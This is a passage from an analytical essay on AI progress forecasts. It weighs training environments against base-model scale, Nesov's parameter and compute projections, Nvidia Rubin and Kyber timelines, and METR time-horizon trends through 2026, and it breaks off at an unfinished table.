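By the same method, memory limited model size most in 2024. That year's compute justified a model with 4.2 trillion parameters, about three times what the servers could handle. In 2026 the 10 trillion parameters fit comfortably in memory, and from 2028 the limit is pretraining compute.

Total parameters grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2028, but active parameters grow only sixfold because the 2028 model uses a smaller share of its parameters at a time. Nesov estimates that 15 times as much compute and a twofold benefit from the sparser design would combine for a 30-fold gain, which repeating data reduces to perhaps 20-fold. He guesses that the 2028 model would surpass Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5. He expects the improvement from 2028 to 2031 to be about two thirds as large.

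Such a model would be expensive to train on environments. If the 2026 model is Mythos 5, which sells for $10 per million input tokens, Nesov expects the 2028 model to sell for about $33, because Rubin's cheaper arithmetic offsets some of the sixfold growth. Its output would cost $165 per million tokens, so the 500,000-token rollout in Mechanize's calculation would cost $82.50 instead of $7.50, and a group of 64 would cost $5,280. These are sale prices, and Nesov thinks they could come down. Still, if Erdil and colleagues are right that labs should match a task's quality to the compute used on it, a larger base model makes good environments more valuable.

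### Objections to the projection

The assumption about data matters most. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov noted that two open models had used 36 and 40 trillion tokens, and he reached 200 trillion by repeating such a dataset five times. His later projection assumes 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them text. If a company had only 40 trillion distinct tokens, then by his rule it would already be short of data in 2026, when the model would grow to about 21 trillion parameters and be trained on the same data twice. The 2028 model would have about 530 trillion parameters and be trained on the data nearly five times.

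Companies could also have more data than he assumes. One commenter mentioned images, video and the code that companies collect from users of subsidised products. None of it is a perfect substitute for natural text. Video is much harder to predict than text, and the commenter cited research in which a token of code was worth less than a token of ordinary language.

Nesov relies on a 2023 experiment in which training on the same data up to about five times was hardly worse than training on an equal amount of new data, and up to 15 passes remained somewhat useful. The datasets in that experiment had fewer than a trillion tokens. A commenter suspected that a dataset 40 times larger is already repetitive in substance, since 10,000 descriptions of churches may all teach the same thing about buildings. The commenter therefore expected repeating it to help much less. Another commenter answered that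 even very large datasets contain facts that appear so rarely that further examples still help. Nobody in the discussion had tested repetition at the larger scale.

Another objection is that Nesov keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed as compute grows. A reader preferred a newer formula, Farseer, in which the best ratio rises with compute, so future models should be smaller and use more data than Nesov expects. Nesov replied that Farseer extrapolates from experiments of at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, several hundred thousand times less than a 2026 run. The reader countered that the older formula's errors follow a pattern even within that small range. If the best ratio for 2026 were twice Nesov's, the ideal model would have about 7 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion, but data would run short sooner.

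Nesov has also changed his figures. In late 2025 he expected the flagship models of late 2026 to have tens of trillions of parameters, because TPUv7 pods could hold them. In the later projection he puts the largest at 10 trillion, because he no longer thinks companies had the compute to train anything larger. I trust the direction of the projection (much larger models by 2028, with too little text to train them ideally) much more than any number in it.

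A shortage of text should make training environments more attractive. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data by attempting tasks, so a company with too little text can use some of its compute for that instead, if it has enough good tasks.

### From launch to large-scale use

Nvidia launched the GB200 NVL72 in 2024, but companies didn't complete gigawatt-scale sites with it until 2026. Factories, installers and construction crews have limited capacity, so deliveries of each generation are spread over a year or two. A forecaster who dates a jump in capability from the launch will usually predict it too early.

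The GB300, the successor to the GB200, belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip family. Sales of that family kept growing in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

Rubin is at an early stage. NVIDIA (2026) presented the platform on 5 January. *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that samples went out soon afterwards, and *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the first paid-for racks shipped in August. Nvidia then sold nearly $20 billion of Rubin products within a quarter, its fastest start ever. The large cloud companies got their systems running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

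The start was modest in physical terms. Tom's Hardware calculated that $20 billion would buy roughly 2,550 to 3,975 racks. At the 225 kilowatts per rack that Nesov uses, they would draw 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts across all of Nvidia's customers. He expects a single leading AI company to have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. The bank Nomura has moved some of the Rubin deliveries it expects from 2026 into 2027, partly because of production constraints, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). So before the second half of 2027, Rubin will probably have little effect on which models companies can offer widely.

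Rubin Ultra is more doubtful. Nvidia designed a new rack for it, called Kyber, with 144 chips in one scale-up system. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis claimed that Kyber had slipped to 2028 and that Nvidia had cancelled a stopgap after customers objected to it (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). The trouble was a large circuit board in the middle of the rack that is hard to manufacture. SemiAnalysis also expected a still larger system, made of eight linked racks, to be late or scarce (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*). If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia has no proven way to give Rubin Ultra a larger scale-up system than the present rack.

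Tu (2026) reports in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* that Nvidia denied the delay and that Taiwanese suppliers thought the problem was unlikely to change the company's chip plans. A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that he did not address Kyber. Nvidia said again in November that its roadmap was on track. These statements don't settle much, because Nvidia could truthfully make them even if one rack in the plan were late.

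Nesov's projection for 2028 assumes that companies have plenty of Kyber racks by then. If Kyber first ships in 2028 and spreads as slowly as the GB200 did, they won't have plenty until around 2030. His formulas suggest that the delay would have a limited effect. A 240-trillion-parameter model would need a chain of 12 ordinary Rubin racks, limiting it to about 35 tokens per second. Alternatively, a company could keep one parameter in eight active and spend the same compute on a model of about 75 trillion parameters, which fits in four ordinary racks. Nesov estimates that this less sparse design wastes about half of the effective compute, which is roughly six months of growth at the pace he projects for 2026 to 2028.

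A Kyber delay would hurt some companies more than others. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* notes that Anthropic trains on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans for up to a million TPUs, drawing more than a gigawatt, during 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports a further agreement for 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, though ITPro could not establish whether those chips will be TPUv7 or newer. These plans and contracts don't show how many chips are running.

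In late 2025 Nesov argued that OpenAI would be unable to serve models as large as its rivals' for most of the time until late 2028 or 2029, unless it got TPUs or something similar. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced plans to buy them. If it gets enough of them by 2028, its models will depend much less on when Kyber arrives. With several suppliers on different schedules, the best available model should also improve more smoothly than any one laboratory's models.

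### When spending stops rising

*Slowdown After 2028* compares the computing power available to OpenAI four years apart. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times as much computing power. That is growth of 3.55 times a year.

Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending. Nesov estimated that a frontier training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that rate the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which he considered just about plausible. The 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he considered plausible only if AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, or about 1.4 times a year. Frontier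 training compute would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

A commenter preferred to start from chip production. He expected the number of AI chips to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year in the long run and each chip to improve by a factor of 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.56. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take about 17 years instead of 22. He and Nesov also discussed Nvidia's profit margins, which might shrink when demand levels off. Nesov calculated that eliminating these margins would cut the cost of a system by at most 60%, a one-time reduction that would save less than three years.

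Tom's Hardware has since reported that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing includes $800 billion of contracts for TPUs and other chips. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, largely for memory. Anthropic's contracts run for years and cover serving customers as well as research, so they don't imply a $770 billion training system. But they make Nesov's $140 billion for 2028 seem more plausible than it did in spring 2025. His later projection also has a gentler slowdown, with pretraining compute growing about 3.9 times a year from 2026 to 2028 and about 2.2 times a year from 2028 to 2031, because he expects companies to keep adding power throughout.

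Epoch AI expects construction times to slow growth even if investors remain willing to pay. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately, but it takes about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of them, one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and four to five years to build the new chip factory that a $300 billion purchase might require. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors also want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. On this estimate, OpenAI's stock of compute, worth about $15 billion in mid-2025, would reach $1 trillion around 2035 instead of 2030.

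That estimate covers all of a company's compute. Epoch AI says training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of that compute. It also admits that lead times can shrink, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The recent contracts are some evidence against this argument's assumption that investors are cautious. Companies are ordering years ahead without waiting for the results of each round, although this doesn't make factories quicker to build.

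Better algorithms might compensate for slower growth in compute, but Nesov expects less from them than most forecasters do. He argues that many improvements help only the models of their time, so multiplying every year's gain together exaggerates the total. In one direct comparison, a modern version of the standard design needed about a fifth as much compute as the original from six years earlier, an efficiency gain of 1.3 times a year. Others estimate three to four times a year. Nesov acknowledges that the comparison leaves out the sparse designs that most large models now use. It also doesn't count better data or later training.

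Greenblatt agreed with Nesov about compute but expected the effects to come later. A company needs time to learn how to do a much larger training run without spoiling it, and its researchers can keep finding improvements for a while on the chips they already have. He thought that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. He guessed that if companies had stopped adding both compute and staff when he wrote, the rate of algorithmic progress would have taken two or three years to halve.

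The same lag should apply when compute speeds up. A company that receives its Rubin racks over 2027 still has to pretrain a model on them, fix whatever breaks at the new size, and find tasks hard enough for the model to learn from. A forecaster who expects a jump from new hardware should spread that jump over a year or more after the racks arrive, and longer if the environments aren't ready.

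## How earlier forecasts treated the question and how they fared

In 2025 several forecasters made predictions that depended on whether environments or base models were limiting agents. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check most of them, at least roughly. Greenblatt's prediction had the widest consequences. He argued that better environments are no reason to expect faster progress.

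### Environments and the existing trend

In a September 2025 essay, Greenblatt expected AI progress to stay close to its trend, though he agreed that training environments mattered. He was replying to people who expected capabilities to jump once laboratories repeated their scale-up of reinforcement learning with good environments. They thought laboratories had greatly increased the compute used for reinforcement learning but had wasted much of it on poor tasks.

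Greenblatt argued that a steady trend is made up of hard-won advances. To people inside a laboratory, each advance looks big enough to speed everything up, but from outside they add up to a fairly straight line, which would have bent downward if the advances had stopped. He believed that better environments had already produced much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so a forecaster who extends the line and then adds something for better environments counts them twice.

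Suppose that time horizons have doubled every six months for three years, and that each doubling came from one new advance. A forecaster who hears of a seventh advance has learned why the next doubling will probably happen. To predict two doublings in the next six months, the forecaster would need evidence that this advance is about twice as large as the earlier ones.

By the same reasoning, a lack of promising ideas would be a bad sign for the trend, which needs a steady supply of them. Greenblatt thinks the supply has kept up because companies have increased their effort exponentially.

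He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend. These were deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and the scaling of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1. A rate of about one a decade implies an 18% chance of at least one in any two-year period. A commenter pointed out that both depended on hardware, since AlexNet moved the computation to graphics chips and later models needed thousands of linked chips. If that pattern holds, the next break is more likely to come from new hardware than from better environments, though two cases are weak evidence.

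Greenblatt also answered several objections:

- **Laboratories had only just begun to take environments seriously, so the existing trend could not include them.** He replied that the extra effort would come from other work that was nearly as useful. Laboratories have always moved people to whatever looks best, and the trend already includes the benefits. The objection would hold if environments had been both neglected and far more valuable than the alternatives, but he saw little public evidence for that.
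- **Laboratories were botching their largest training runs and would soon stop.** He expected them to keep botching runs, because each one is the first at a new size or on a new cluster. A fourfold loss of effective compute is also worth only about half a year of progress. A company that was losing more could train at a quarter of the size until it had fixed the problem.
- **OpenAI had a secret advance in checking answers, which had won it a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.** He guessed that this was worth less than three months of progress on agents that write software, where tests already check the work. Google DeepMind had done about as well, probably without the same advance.
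- **AI systems would soon build good environments themselves.** He expected the benefit to arrive gradually.

There is now some evidence on the last point, and Greenblatt's answer has held up for more than a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents, working on their own, succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. For building training and evaluation environments, the figure was only 29%, as the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes. METR gave models a similar job, designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

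His reply about neglected environments is the weakest, because it assumes that laboratories prioritize sensibly. A commenter doubted this because laboratories are short of people and can test only a few ideas at a time. They could leave a valuable option unused for a year or more, and progress would speed up when someone took it.

### A short and noisy line

The argument also depends on a trend reliable enough to extrapolate. One reader agreed with Greenblatt's conclusion but objected to his heavy reliance on METR's time horizons. Without the very noisy estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3, the trend covered only about two years, compared with decades for Moore's law.

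The record is so short that two forecasters could both extend the trend and still disagree widely. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025, Greenblatt put the horizon doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Over two years, horizons would grow 42-fold at the 2025 rate and 11-fold at the historical one, a difference of almost a factor of four.

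Earlier in 2025, Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. On those arguments, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August if companies scaled up reinforcement learning and got their large runs to work. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two to three hours, which gave Greenblatt his own reason for caution.

Critics also doubt that the horizon measures anything important. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can score them all, they involve no other people or agents, mistakes seldom carry a penalty, and the tasks seldom require careful use of a scarce resource. He adds that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not show whether an agent is dependable.

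Witkin's point about scoring matters for environments because the tasks a program can score are also the ones laboratories can most easily use for reinforcement learning. METR's line should therefore reflect gains from environments more fully than a broader measure would, which makes it even riskier to add those gains again. The line may also be a poor guide to work that nobody can grade.

A steady trend can still feel like a jump to the people using the models. One commenter gave the example of a team that tries each new model on its own code. Several releases are too unreliable to use, and then one can handle the routine parts. The team notices an enormous change, although that release may have improved no more than the one before it. Later releases may seem disappointing because the team already delegates the routine work and doesn't yet trust a model with the rest.

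### METR's trend through 2026

By the middle of 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded in July, Wiblin said that time horizons had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. But the latest estimates were very uncertain. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

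In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by *The Information* and writes that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

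These figures allow a rough test of a prediction Nesov made soon after GPT-5 came out. He suggested that horizons had been growing faster because companies were quickly raising their spending on RLVR to the level of pretraining, which they could do only once. If the acceleration stopped soon, RLVR would have moved the older trend forward by less than a year.

The table starts from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and doubles it every seven months. The last column shows how much later the older trend would have reached each model's actual horizon.

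| Model | Release | Older trend | METR's estimate | Lead over the older trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 32 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.2 hours | 3 hours | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.1 hours | 12 hours | 17 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4.3 hours | about 40 hours | 23 months |

Nesov's "less than a year" was about right when he wrote it, but the lead then grew to nearly two years. The later rows are uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.6 allows a lead of 9 to 35 months and METR measured Astra on a changed set of tasks. Even so, forecasters who expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 were probably wrong.

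Nesov's prediction depended on a condition that hasn't been met so far. We can't tell from the horizons whether RLVR kept producing gains or something else took over. An early 2026 analysis on LessWrong also predicted slower growth once reinforcement learning became a sizable share of compute spending, but said this could take until 2027.

Greenblatt's prediction looks better if "the trend" means the faster one since 2024. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours, his 135-day doubling time gives about 22 hours by Astra's release. METR's estimate is less than one doubling above that, which is well within the noise.

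The Epoch Capabilities Index also suggests continuous progress. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year gives a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points gives one every 3.7 months. A fairly steady rise in the index is therefore enough to explain the rapid growth in horizons, without any sudden benefit from environments.

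Anthropic may be an exception. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported in November that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI assistance can include help with building environments, so this estimate doesn't show how much environments contributed. METR's analysis of bottlenecks might have helped answer that, but Anthropic had METR redact it along with some other key findings. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

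### When agent training would get a fair test

Nesov expected the models of 2026 to give the first fair view of RLVR for agents. He thought that by 2027 any remaining failures would reflect the method itself rather than early technical problems. He later supported this with the history of chatbots. After OpenAI showed what to do, Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up, and Google took more than two years. He therefore expected companies to need about two years to do RLVR well.

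A commenter saw at least a 50% chance that all this would happen about twice as fast. The commenter thought that if training for agency worked at all, the result would be clear by the end of 2025 or early 2026.

The first convincing agents came slightly earlier than Nesov's estimate for a first fair view. Wiblin traces the change in opinion to Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop, and two months later he said he had never felt so far behind in his profession. But the view wasn't settled by early 2026, because several later models again did much better than forecasters expected. Nesov's estimate for a settled view can't be scored until the end of 2027.

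His reason for the delay, that agents needed another scale-up of pretraining, has held up less well. In late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict unseen text. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2.

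Yet Greenblatt lists Codex 5.2, OpenAI's coding agent from the GPT-5.2 generation, among the systems that clearly exceeded his expectations. OpenAI therefore seems to have made its agents much more useful without a base model that was better at predicting text. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning and its environments can produce reliability that Nesov expected from pretraining.

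The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. The company says it had little unseen text to test on, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. The graph also leaves out Opus 4.5, the model that changed most people's minds.

The participant who doubted language-model agents in 2025 had pointed to their failure to run a vending-machine business. Wiblin reports that on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of such a business, models were finishing with about $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has also put models in charge of real businesses. Its shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, and its café in Stockholm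 from $18,000 to $2,000 in two. Rent accounts for most of the shop's loss, and many new cafés fail under human managers too. The doubter's complaint still holds in a weaker form, since agents have become much better at running a business but still do it badly.

Mechanize's forecast of a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026 was probably too high, judging by the prices buyers and sellers reported half a year earlier. It may have been right for the most complex software tasks.

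### Greenblatt's revision

In spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). "Full automation" means that a company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. He gave 30% to a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose its researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He warned that his estimates were unstable.

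He was most clearly wrong about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. He now put the ratio at about 20 and thought it could plausibly be well above 100. But on ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons were only a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

He gives several reasons for the revision. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, and Opus 4.6 beat them again. He had seen agents complete software projects that would take people months or years, including a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) written almost entirely by Claude. Better scaffolds helped more on very large tasks than he had realised. He also expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, mostly for pretraining, and large gains from it. He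 had previously expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be a good deal faster.

He gives two reasons for the success on easily checked tasks. Such tasks are suitable for training with RLVR, and the agent can write its own tests as it works, see what fails and keep fixing it. An agent that makes many mistakes can still finish a huge project this way, as long as it eventually notices them.

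If an agent repairs nearly all its errors, task length hardly matters, and each doubling of its time horizon is easier than the last. Greenblatt believes that agents have already reached this stage on easily checked software tasks. For the end of 2026, he predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

Nobody seems to have measured the 50% horizon on exactly these tasks, but Astra's result gives a rough check. If the horizon on METR's tasks is one working week and the ratio is 20, the horizon on easily checked tasks is 20 weeks. Reaching one working year would require a ratio of about 50, and reaching a decade would require about 500. The lower end of his prediction is therefore possible, but the upper end looks too high.

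The revision doesn't contradict his argument about the trend, but it shows that the argument is of little use for predicting progress on particular kinds of work. Progress on the broad index stayed fairly close to its earlier pace while agents improved enormously on software tasks that can be checked automatically. A forecaster could have been right about the average and very wrong about which jobs agents would soon be able to do. A commenter in 2025 had expected a similar leap in computer use once somebody assembled a large enough set of graphical tasks with clear success criteria. Such a leap could happen without changing the overall trend much.

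Greenblatt thinks base models still matter, mainly for what he calls taste, the ability to make good choices when the answer isn't obvious. He thinks agents lack taste, that they get it from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it doesn't transfer well between fields. In fields that laboratories don't train on heavily, taste therefore improves mainly through pretraining, which he thinks advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

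Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, predicted that the next generation of models would owe much of its improvement to pretraining. Users would therefore notice especially large gains in skills that reinforcement learning does little to improve, whereas the gains of 2025 had been mostly in skills well suited to reinforcement learning.

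The record so far is not encouraging for that prediction. The most dramatic gains with Mythos were in cybersecurity, which suits reinforcement learning extremely well. In METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they failed to design useful evaluations. They may have improved at such work without becoming useful at it, and nobody has a good scale for comparing progress on vague tasks with progress on clear ones.

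Greenblatt may also have underestimated how much AI would speed up research. In April he guessed that AI tools made overall progress at the leading companies 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress there about 1.8 times as fast. The bottom of METR's range would put the speedup at about 1.24, so the two estimates could be close.

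### What current forecasts include

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its dates more than Greenblatt has. In early 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. Its December 2025 model moved the arrival of a fully automated coder to May 2031 and of superintelligence to July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). In February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in its scenario and put AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

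The group's forecasters then moved their dates earlier again in response to METR's report on Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, in November they all expected an AI that surpasses human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration on the scale that occurred. thezvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

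These forecasts include the two inputs only indirectly. 一色 says the December model added limits on power, data centres and chips, which determine how large a base model can be, but does not list environments as a limit. The November update extrapolates benchmark scores and the speed-up from AI, and treats research taste as the main thing that still requires people. If environments become scarce, such a forecast will change only after the scores have slowed. Some of the group's large swings probably come from relying on overall rates, which are hard to estimate from a few months of data.

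Wiblin does treat base models separately. He expects companies to train a new largest-ever model every year or two, with a sudden improvement each time and progress at the old rate in between. He based this on the jump at Mythos and the slower progress over the following two months, and said that two data points couldn't settle it. Later evidence counts against his forecast. thezvi argues that the public models alone could be read as one step at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models show a continuing acceleration.

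The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. Like the prediction site Metaculus, it mainly asks for dates or probabilities. Participants may have thought hard about environments or base models, but a combined date doesn't show either factor separately. For example, a median of 2035 could come from people who expect a long shortage of environments, people who expect a chip shortage, or a mix of the two.

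Naam prefers to start from agents' performance in real work at AI companies. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on capability indexes and METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while an employee who knows it might need only a tenth as long. Adjusting for a full factor of ten would still leave the estimates three to four times as long as Naam's.

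OpenAI's figures also suggest that how fast agents' time horizon grows depends on the success rate used to measure it. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If October's success rate keeps falling by 11 points each time task length doubles, it would reach 23% at about 12 hours, four times the length at which agents had that rate in March. The 23% horizon would then have doubled every three and a half months, as fast as METR's trend. By contrast, Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on that trend implied. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved, so neither growth rate is a clean measure of the models.

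## Combining the two views in one forecast

A forecaster can account for both environments and base models. Every agent needs both, and the value of improving one depends on how the two combine.

### Two formulas

Let E be a laboratory's stock of good environments and B the quality of its base model, scaled so that the two are balanced when E = B. In economics, a production function is a formula that calculates output from inputs such as these. Two simple production functions lead to very different conclusions about bottlenecks.

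If capability is min(E, B), it equals the smaller input. With E at 4 and B at 1, doubling B doubles capability, while doubling E adds nothing. If capability is √(E × B), doubling either input multiplies capability by √2, a gain of 41%, regardless of how much of that input there already is. Neither input is then more limiting per doubling, so a forecaster can only ask which doubling is cheaper or will arrive sooner.

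The formulas also imply different spending. Under the minimum, a laboratory should keep the two inputs level, so it should spend a smaller share of its budget on environments if they get cheaper. Under the square root, it should split its budget evenly whatever the prices. More generally, if capability is E^a × B^(1−a), the best share for environments is a. A laboratory that spends a twentieth as much on environments as on compute would then have an a of about 0.05, and doubling its environments would raise capability by only about 3%. Under the minimum, environments could still be essential despite their small share of the budget. The 3% figure also assumes that laboratories divide their money well and buy all their environments, though they build many themselves.

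Suppose E and B both start at 1, E doubles every year, and B stays at 1 for two years until new chips make it four times as good. If capability is the minimum of E and B, it stays flat for two years and then quadruples. If capability is the square root of their product, it reaches 1.4 after one year and 2 after two, then doubles to 4 when the chips arrive. Getting the chips a year late delays every milestone by a year under the minimum, but under the square root, capability still reaches 2 on time.

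The right formula is probably somewhere between the minimum and the square root. A model that never passes a task learns nothing from more tasks of the same difficulty, which fits the minimum. But Google and OpenAI both stayed at the frontier in 2025 with very different mixtures of the two inputs, which fits the square root. The harmonic mean, 2/(1/E + 1/B), is a reasonable compromise. With E at 4 and B at 1, doubling E adds 11% and doubling B adds 67%, so B is clearly scarcer, but more E still helps.

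These percentages mean little until someone chooses a unit for capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, the way each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. If capability means the time horizon, a 41% gain is half a doubling, or about 2.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the rule of thumb that Naam mentions. On that index, the inputs add instead of multiplying, because each doubling of either one adds about 2.5 points. The minimum is less sensitive to the choice of unit, since an input that adds nothing on one scale adds nothing on any other.

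### Predictions and updates

On the environments view, agents should improve one domain at a time as labs build practice tasks. On the base-model view, they should improve across many domains when a larger model arrives, and more slowly in between. A forecaster can write down both predictions before a release.

The predictions are about how much models improve in each field, which is easy to confuse with how well they perform there. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 72% of technical questions but only 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run and serve models. Both patterns could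 fit either view, because some work is harder than other work. To test the views, a forecaster needs the previous model's scores in the same fields and some idea of which fields the company had newly trained on.

Suppose a company adds practice tasks in a new domain, and its next model improves sharply there and nowhere else. A forecaster might give such a spike a probability of 0.6 if environments are the limit and 0.2 if the base model is. Seeing the spike would then turn even odds into 3 to 1 for environments, a probability of 75%. If no spike appeared, the probabilities would be 0.4 and 0.8, and even odds would become 2 to 1 for the base model.

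This works only if the forecaster names the domain in advance. Suppose the company added practice in five domains, and the same probabilities apply to each independently. At least one spike is then 99% likely on the environments view and 67% likely on the base-model view, so a forecaster who searches the results and finds a spike should move only from even odds to about 1.5 to 1 for the environments view. If exactly two of the five domains spiked, even odds would move only to 3² × 0.5³ = 1.125 to 1, which is hardly evidence at all, even though either spike could look persuasive on its own.

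The choice of models can mislead in the same way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index with only public models, only Opus models, and only the largest model of each period, and different selections suggested different interpretations. METR's evidence counted against a single jump at Mythos, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's own fit makes the slope 1.9 times as steep since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who wants to use the next few models as a test should decide now which ones will count.

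### From three hours to a working month

We can see how much the dispute affects a forecast date by estimating when the 80% horizon, about 3.1 hours in May 2026, will reach a working month, or 167 hours. That takes log₂(167/3.1) = 5.75 doublings.

| Assumption | Doublings left | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
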